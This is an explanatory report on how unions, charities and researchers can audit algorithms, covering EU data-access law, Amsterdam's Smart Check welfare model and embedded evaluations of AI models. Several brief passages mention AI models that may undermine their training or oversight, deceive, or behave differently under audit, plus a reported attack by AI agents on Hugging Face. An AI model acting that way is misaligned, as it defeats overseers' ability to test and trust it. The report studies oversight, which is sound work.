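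Since 2021, Spain has required employers to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to jobs. Bonnet Parejo (2025), in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, describes how the union federation CCOO used this requirement against Foundever, a call-centre company that planned shifts and breaks with an algorithm. On 4 July 2025 the National High Court ruled that Foundever had violated trade union freedom by withholding the algorithm's rules, and ordered it to give the union sufficient information about the parameters.

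The judges held that the information was not a trade secret and that the company could not use data protection as an excuse. According to Bonnet Parejo, the judges still accepted that an employer may have good reasons for confidentiality in other cases. They suggested that the employer could then show documents under supervision, anonymise variables or give access to experts the parties appoint.

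The Platform Work Directive creates similar rights across the EU, but only at digital labour platforms such as Uber, not at call centres like Foundever. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use, what the main parameters are and how much each one matters. Most unions lack a technical partner, but the directive lets representatives bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable cost.

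Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to know what representatives will learn from it. While the directive was still a proposal, James Farrar of ADCU warned that it would be a "paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. Uber's conduct after the Amsterdam judgment makes his worry reasonable.

Even if a union knows that acceptance rates affect how trips are allocated, it would still need records to find out whether parents, who may have to turn down evening work, receive fewer offers.

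### The proposal to narrow access requests

Organisations can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but they have to prove that it is. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing this rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, an organisation could refuse or charge a fee if someone "abuses" their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the organisation would need to show only to a reasonable level that a request was excessive.

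The argument for the change is that some people use access requests as leverage. The Commission's examples include someone who provokes a refusal to claim compensation, and someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Answering such requests costs money and does nothing for privacy. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities also welcomed a clearer definition of abuse, but they want it to depend on abusive intention.

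Campaigners object that the wording would also apply to legitimate uses. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

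EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. The assessment's list of deletions does not include the change to access requests. In mid-July 2026 the GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

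The campaigners seem right about the wording, even if the Commission is mainly concerned about extortion. On a narrow reading, drivers who request their trip records to study their pay are not trying to protect their data, and a company could refuse 258 of them on that ground. Each driver would then have to complain to an authority or go to court. A test based on abusive intention would still let organisations refuse people who offer to withdraw a request in exchange for money, but it would make it harder to refuse workers who want to check how an algorithm sets their pay.

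## What does EU platform law open to researchers and non-profits?

An Uber driver can request only their own records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives some outsiders a right to data about everyone who uses a service. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are now 28 of these, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). They include LinkedIn, Booking.com and Temu (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), but no ride-hailing app.

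### Who can ask for what

Article 40 has two routes. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public on the service, and paragraph 4 covers data that is not.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, follower counts | What each user was shown, results of internal tests |
| Who decides on the request | The platform | A national regulator |
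| Where the applicant must work | Non-profits of any kind can qualify | A research organisation |
| Must the applicant publish the results? | No | Yes, free of charge |

On both routes, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. They must also be studying a "systemic risk" in the EU. The DSA's broad list of such risks includes illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

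The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) confirm that paragraph 12 is open to researchers at "not-for-profit bodies, organisations and associations". A trade union, a claimants' association or a legal-aid charity could therefore request public data if someone there does research. A non-profit newsroom probably could too, but a commercial newspaper would find it harder to show that it is independent of commercial interests.

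Paragraph 4 excludes most of these groups. The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from a 2019 copyright directive, which covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is scientific research. Such a body must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. No company that controls it may get privileged access to the results.

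The DSA's preamble adds that civil society organisations may count as research organisations if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that only researchers at academic institutions can apply. The law is a little broader than that, but a charity relying on the preamble would have to persuade a regulator that research is central to its work. A specialist such as AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, might succeed, but a tenants' union or legal-aid clinic almost certainly could not.

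These groups could still work through a university. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for paragraph 4, lets applicants use an employment contract or "any other form of legal association" to prove their affiliation. A union's researcher with a visiting post at a university might therefore qualify, though the union itself would not.

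### An application for non-public data

Suppose a women's employment charity suspects that a very large job site shows well-paid vacancies to men more often than to women. Public data would show which vacancies exist but not who saw them, so the charity asks a university team to apply under paragraph 4.

Each team member has to prove their affiliation and declare that they have no commercial interest in the project. The team also has to say who is paying for the research and how much, and link the project to a systemic risk, in this case discrimination. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) points out that researchers may use the data "solely" to study such risks or the measures against them. The charity therefore could not search the records for evidence in one woman's lawsuit, although her lawyer could cite the published results.

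Next, the team describes the data it wants and explains why it needs the data for the period in question. The regulation's examples include histories of what individual users saw, data on how advertisers target people, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries a feature on some users. The job site might hold all of these, but Seiling and colleagues note that applicants have to request specific data without knowing what a platform collects. Platforms must publish catalogues to help, but according to Bruns these are still superficial. Applicants may also ask for data that a catalogue leaves out.

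The application must also include a security plan. If the team requests personal data, it needs a legal basis under the GDPR and must show that it has assessed the risks to the people concerned.

The team can send all this to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in its own country or in the country where the platform is established. The coordinator in the platform's country decides either way. For most of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to refuse or to send the platform a "reasoned request", an order to provide the data by a set date and under set conditions. It might let the team download the records, or require the team to analyse them in a secure environment that prevents copying.

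The job site can then ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. Under the regulation, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse, though they may justify stricter conditions. If the job site claims that the records would reveal how it ranks vacancies, the regulator has to consider how likely and serious the harm is, and whether the conditions already prevent it.

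A platform that dislikes the answer can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part.

The stages can take 145 working days plus 30 days, or about eight months. The first decision can take 80 working days, and the request for changes can take up to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The platform then has five working days to ask for mediation, the parties have 20 to start it, and the mediation can last 40 more. The process can take longer if the regulator extends its deadline or the platform goes to court. The law firm Matheson advises platforms that they may need to appeal as soon as they receive a reasoned request if they think the researcher is entitled to no data at all. Refused applicants have 14 days to ask for a review under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

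### Applications so far

Researchers have been able to apply for data access since late October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer to granting it.

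Four months later, Bruns reported that regulators had approved none of the 49 applications. The normal deadline of 80 working days had passed for all of them by then, since 80 working days from 19 May ends in about the second week of September. Some were probably still open because the regulator had extended the deadline or asked for more information. No approval appears to have become public by early December.

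*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, is a rejected applicant's account of why a data request to TikTok failed. Three researchers at two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably deliver, reported content, and internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026.

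The application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved their affiliation, although full-time university posts are presumably among the easiest cases for that condition. Their documents were also in the wrong language. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be only advisory, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The regulator also wanted more detail on their independence, their security measures, their reasons for requesting the data and the time period, and what they would publish without exposing personal data.

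Some of this was bad luck or haste, since the team applied before the regulators had issued much of their guidance, and later applicants can avoid the language mistake. But two of the three had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, and they had written their security plan to the standard that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and preparing it as an institution, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They also accept that strict requirements are appropriate for data this sensitive.

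Few charities have such staff, and small research groups may not either. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a 2025 paper, describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to complete the application for data. For now, the employment charity should probably look for a university that has already been through the process.

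### Enforcing access to public data

Under paragraph 12 no regulator vets the applicant, so access should be quicker. In practice, the platform decides who qualifies, and it has an interest in refusing access. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), most platforms require a formal application, and many make researchers accept long contracts. Platforms have also refused projects on the ground that the research was not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. Seiling and colleagues report that some platforms also stall.

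The data can also differ from what users see, because platforms choose which formats, accounts and past records to include. An auditor could undercount scam adverts because the platform left out the format that scammers use. Volunteers could check for this by recording what they see on the platform and comparing it with the platform's data.

The Commission has opened proceedings over public data against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments in June 2025. That October, the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, which Peers describes as its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. Only part of the fine concerned researchers, as it also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The Commission objected to obstacles in X's application process and to terms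 of service that banned eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages.

The decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings against X, too late for anyone who had wanted data on a particular election. A non-profit that a platform turns down can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission looks only for a pattern of breaches and does not rule on individual cases. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. A German court did order X to share data with researchers, and X challenged the order.

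### What could researchers ask about ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but Xinhua reports that the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web.

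That reasoning may limit what researchers can access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties, which include data access and independent audits, apply to ChatGPT's search function. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. If someone asks whether they qualify for housing support and ChatGPT answers from its training alone, OpenAI could argue that the answer is outside the scope of Article 40. The Commission will have to decide which uses of ChatGPT the article covers.

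Paragraph 12 will probably yield little, because ChatGPT writes most answers for one user in private. Paragraph 4 looks more useful. By analogy with the regulation's examples, a university working with a claimants' organisation could ask for:

- a sample of answers to questions about benefits, with the websites that ChatGPT cited
- records of how answers vary with the user's language or stored personal details
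- results of tests that OpenAI ran before changing the search function
- a log of changes to the rules on which questions it refuses

With the first two, the researchers could check whether people who ask in Arabic get wrong advice more often than people who ask in German. They could run part of this test by typing in questions themselves, but they would have to guess what real claimants ask. The regulation does not mention a model's weights, and a regulator would probably ask why the researchers needed them when records of answers would do. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal illness, debt or immigration status, so the security conditions would likely be strict.

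### Pressure on outside investigators

Before the DSA, investigators who did not want to depend on a platform's goodwill had to collect data without its permission. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what Instagram showed them, and about 1,500 people took part. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, Instagram's owner, disputed the method and told the organisation in 2021 that the project broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project that July because it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of that size.

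In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on X. The company alleged that the non-profit had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and driven away advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the organisation for its speech. X appealed.

Platforms can also make research harder without threatening anyone, by withdrawing the tools researchers use. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts.

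The decision against X should help people who scrape public posts in the EU, because platforms can no longer rely so easily on a blanket ban in their terms. The decision would help a project like AlgorithmWatch's less. Seiling and colleagues class a person's history of recommendations as non-public data, which comes under paragraph 4. AlgorithmWatch would have to qualify as a research organisation to demand such data from Instagram. Otherwise, it would have to ask volunteers for the data again.

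### The UK has no such right yet

Britain left the EU before the DSA became law. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create a system of researcher access, but ministers have yet to decide how it would work. In September 2026, an expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Final report*).

The taskforce recommends clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, a more standardised way for users to donate their data, and a new statutory body to accredit researchers and manage secure access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, adds that a legal "safe harbor" could later protect scraping for research. The new body would be the closest equivalent to paragraph 4 and would take the longest to build.

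The first two proposals may matter more to unions and charities. A safe harbour could protect a small organisation from the kind of lawsuit AlgorithmWatch feared, as long as Parliament did not reserve it for universities. Data donation would let these groups study what their own members see without first persuading a regulator that they are research institutes. Neither proposal would give researchers access to a platform's internal tests, so those in Britain would still need the new body or the company's consent to see them.

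## How can outsiders test a system without receiving a copy?

An owner that refuses to hand over its code or records can still let outsiders use them under supervision. The table describes four ways to arrange this structured access. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.

| | What the auditor sees | What the auditee controls | What can go wrong |
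|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The system's answers to inputs the auditor makes up | Price, speed, terms of use and the version that answers | The owner blocks the account or changes the system halfway through the test |
| Research API | Extras as well, such as raw scores or a version without safety filters | Who gets in, which extras they get and often what they may publish | The auditor softens its findings to keep its access |
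| Secure room or computing environment | Real records or the model itself, on the owner's machines | The software, the opening hours and what leaves the room | The owner watches the work or holds back results |
| Remote execution | Totals from tests that the auditor wrote | The data, the computer and the run itself | The owner runs the tests on the wrong data, by mistake or on purpose |

A public API gives black-box access, which would let the legal-aid clinic in the invented city run thousands of made-up claimants through the scoring program overnight. A research API gives more access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw text of the model's reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

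Owners have some reason to be careful about giving evaluators more than a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind those answers may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. They suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file opened and rooms where staff escort visitors.

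Staff of the Dutch human rights institute analysed childcare benefit records on the tax authority's own laptops, an arrangement similar to a secure room. The institute had the legal power to demand complete data. Without that power, a tenants' union in the same arrangement would have had to accept whatever data the authority provided.

Remote execution suits cases where the law forbids the auditor even to look at the records. The best-documented example comes from Amsterdam.

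### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the investigations. An internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

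The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that roughly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a reader can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model marked applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. An employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, and another made the final decision on the benefit, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

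The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Officials had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label was also subjective, as the city admitted, so the model could learn any bias the caseworkers had.

### What claimants' representatives said

In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's account of the project, the presentation covered the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

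The council's members argued that treating a year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. They also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but kept developing the model, and the council stopped taking part.

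Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union that helps claimants, feared officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in it.

De Koning may be right that no test result would have won the council over, but that is partly because two of the council's three objections were not about test results. A model can be free of bias and still use more personal data than its purpose justifies. The council could have checked its remaining objection, about bias, if it had been given the right access. It had a presentation and a discussion, but apparently no chance to choose a test.

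The city abolished the council in January 2024, saying an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The advisory council that replaced it has up to twelve seats, of which clients or their organisations hold at least six under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

### The city's own fairness tests

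Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
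| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On the measure in the last row, the model treated Dutch nationals worse.

No adjustment could have made all four rows equal. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group that needed no investigation:

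17.7 ÷ 43.9 ≈ 40% and 13.7 ÷ 25.9 ≈ 53%.

As long as those shares differ, two groups with equal figures in the second row must have unequal figures in the third, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. In this case, narrowing the gap on one measure did widen it on another. Lighthouse Reports says this will always happen, which is too strong because a bad model can improve on several measures at once.

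In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few system owners do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

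The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that had turned out fine, it did the reverse. This removed most of the association in the data between errors and traits common among non-Western applicants. After retraining, the two groups' shares of wrongful flags were almost equal.

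Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was not persuaded. He wrote to officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

### Running the reporters' code

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023. After its long dispute with Rotterdam, Lighthouse was surprised when Amsterdam complied immediately. The city released the code, the technical documentation and several versions of the model, so the reporters could invent an applicant and see what score the model gave.

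They could not see how the model had treated real applicants. The GDPR barred the city from sharing rows of data about them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. A row that lists someone's assets, housing and past benefits is personal data under the GDPR even without a name, if someone could work out whom it describes.

The reporters therefore wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned totals. For each group, they received four counts:

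- people the model rightly flagged
- people it wrongly flagged
- people it rightly left alone
- people it should have flagged but missed

The groups were defined by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The totals covered the original training and test data, the 2022 trial and the later pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. Four such counts per group are enough to calculate every row in the table above, so the reporters could apply fairness measures that the city had not chosen.

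They could also ask about people the city had not considered. The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the reweighting meant to help migrants widened that gap. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. This is probably the best argument from this case for letting outsiders write the tests, since no one could have found the problem by reading the city's reports.

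Testing was slow, taking about eight months, and it depended on trusting the city. The reporters acknowledge that the city could have invented the numbers, though they saw no sign of it and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions stayed the same.

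Totals also cover only the comparisons the auditor thought to request. Each group that Lighthouse Reports lists is defined by a single trait, so the totals can't be used to check de Zwart's point about migrant women. The reporters could have checked it in minutes with the records, but under remote execution they would have had to ask the city to run another analysis.

### Why the city dropped the model

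In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more problem cases than the city's normal intake. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but it might not have removed the bias.

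A more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias, since part of a 22% gap could be due to chance with so few applications. The claim of better performance is harder to accept, given the rise in investigations.

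In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own test had found them biased too. Van der Vliet said her group had always called the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wished the city had dealt with the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants instead.

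The reporters published their audit in June 2025, so it explained the failure but did not cause the decision. Amsterdam was also unusually willing to be audited, because it was proud of the model when the request arrived.

### Research access to AI models

Structured access to general-purpose AI models began as a way to restrict users rather than to check the models' owners. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use powerful models at arm's length, mostly through cloud services, instead of publishing them, so that dangerous abilities would not spread. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research. Charnock and colleagues cite them for the point that an interface can let evaluators use some white-box testing tools without receiving the model's parameters.

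*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what such researchers would need, including permission to fine-tune a model (train it further to bring out other abilities), older versions for comparison, and the filters and other software that surround a model in a finished product. Some of these early plans included community groups. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two early programmes that admitted people from civil society institutions as well as academics.

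A community organisation can still get limited support from AI developers in 2026 to test their models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that non-profits qualify if they conduct research, and that they can receive up to $1,000 of credit for a year. OpenAI lists fairness and social impact among the topics it wants to support, so a claimants' association could apply to study whether ChatGPT gives people wrong advice about benefits. But the credit covers only publicly available models, which anyone can pay to query. Anthropic has run a similar programme for safety and alignment research, and it also excludes non-public models.

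The largest schemes help scientists use AI rather than examine it. OpenAI is giving 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic is offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted access to its model Claude.

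Deeper access goes to a few specialist organisations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models during those two months. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

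OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. They work under a protocol that includes a secure on-site environment, the closest thing the AI industry has to a secure room. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

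In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The article also reports that OpenAI removes confidential information before the assessors publish. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

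Apollo's agreement allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This term would be worth copying elsewhere because it lets readers judge how much a clean result means, even if some of the evidence stays secret.

None of the four organisations represents the people AI systems make decisions about, and they mostly ask whether a model could escape control. A union that wanted to know how a model ranks job applicants would have to persuade one of the four to add that question, or settle for testing the model through a public API.

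### A safe harbour for testers

Someone who tests a model through a public API can lose their account. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a women's organisation has to type what a stalker would type, which may break the terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith, public-interest research that follows established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from closure.

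It is hard to decide who is acting in good faith, since a real stalker could also claim to be doing research. The proposal's most important condition is that companies should not make this decision alone. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved it to their "sole discretion". A company might accept an outside reviewer more readily if testers registered their plans in advance, although registration would burden small groups.

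OpenAI's current terms do not provide a technical safe harbour. Researchers in its access programme are still bound by its usage policies, and if OpenAI suspends their accounts, they must appeal to the company after they have already lost access. The risk of suspension is small for a claimants' association that only asks about housing support, but much greater for groups that test for abuse, self-harm or fraud, because their test questions look like misuse.

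### Was it the real system?

An auditor who never holds the system needs some reason to believe that the owner tested the right model on the right data. Even well-resourced evaluators can lack this assurance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute was unable to run tests to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5 and that other external testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not check. A system may also behave differently when it is under audit, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of testing a model just before release.

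Technical methods can reduce how much outsiders have to trust the system's operator. Suppose the benefits office agrees to run the clinic's tests. Before seeing the tests, the office publishes a digital fingerprint of its program and its records. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one digit. If the office swaps in a fairer model after reading the tests, the clinic will notice that the fingerprint has changed. However, the office could still make up the totals it reports.

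To prevent this, the office could run the tests in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave takes in the clinic's tests, the program and the records, and returns the totals with a signature from the chip confirming which code ran. The clinic can also have the test code check the fingerprints. The clinic then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not the office.

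A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware. The office's computer produces the totals along with a certificate that the clinic can check. Producing a valid certificate is practically impossible unless the totals follow from the fingerprinted program and records, and the certificate reveals nothing else about the program or records.

Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on very large models, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Computing demands should be less of an obstacle for a model with 15 inputs, like Smart Check. The Amsterdam reporters had no such proof, but they had the model, so they could at least have asked the city to score some invented applicants and compared those scores with their own.

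Even a perfect proof covers only the files that the office fingerprinted, and the office could still score claimants with a different program. The clinic could check for this with subject access requests, by asking randomly chosen claimants to obtain their real scores and comparing these with the scores from the fingerprinted program. If the two programs gave different scores to one claimant in twenty, the chance that fifty claimants would all match is

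0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

so the clinic would catch the switch about 92% of the time. To escape detection, the office would have to send false data to individual claimants, which would itself break data protection law.

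## What do laws that require audits give to the people affected?

All the routes so far start with an outsider asking for access. An audit mandate applies even if nobody asks, which should help people who do not know that a system is scoring them. How much they gain depends on the answers to the four questions in the table.

| | Who audits? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who sees the result? | What can an affected person do? |
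|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring tools | An outside auditor, who needs no licence | The employer or the software's vendor | Anyone who finds the summary online | Complain to the city, or sue under other discrimination laws |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | An audit firm | The platform | Regulators, and the public with confidential parts removed | Complain to a national regulator |
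| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | Usually the company that provides the system | The same company | Authorities on request; the public gets only a declaration | Complain to a national authority |
| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights impact assessment | The organisation that uses the system | The same organisation | A national authority; the public gets a summary if the user is a public body | Complain, or ask for an explanation of a decision |
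| Dutch Court of Audit | State auditors | The Court, from public funds | Parliament and the public | Cite the findings to politicians or in court |

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use software that scores or screens job applicants only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city does not approve auditors. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest.

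The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

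As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, but the law does not require it to act on a low ratio.

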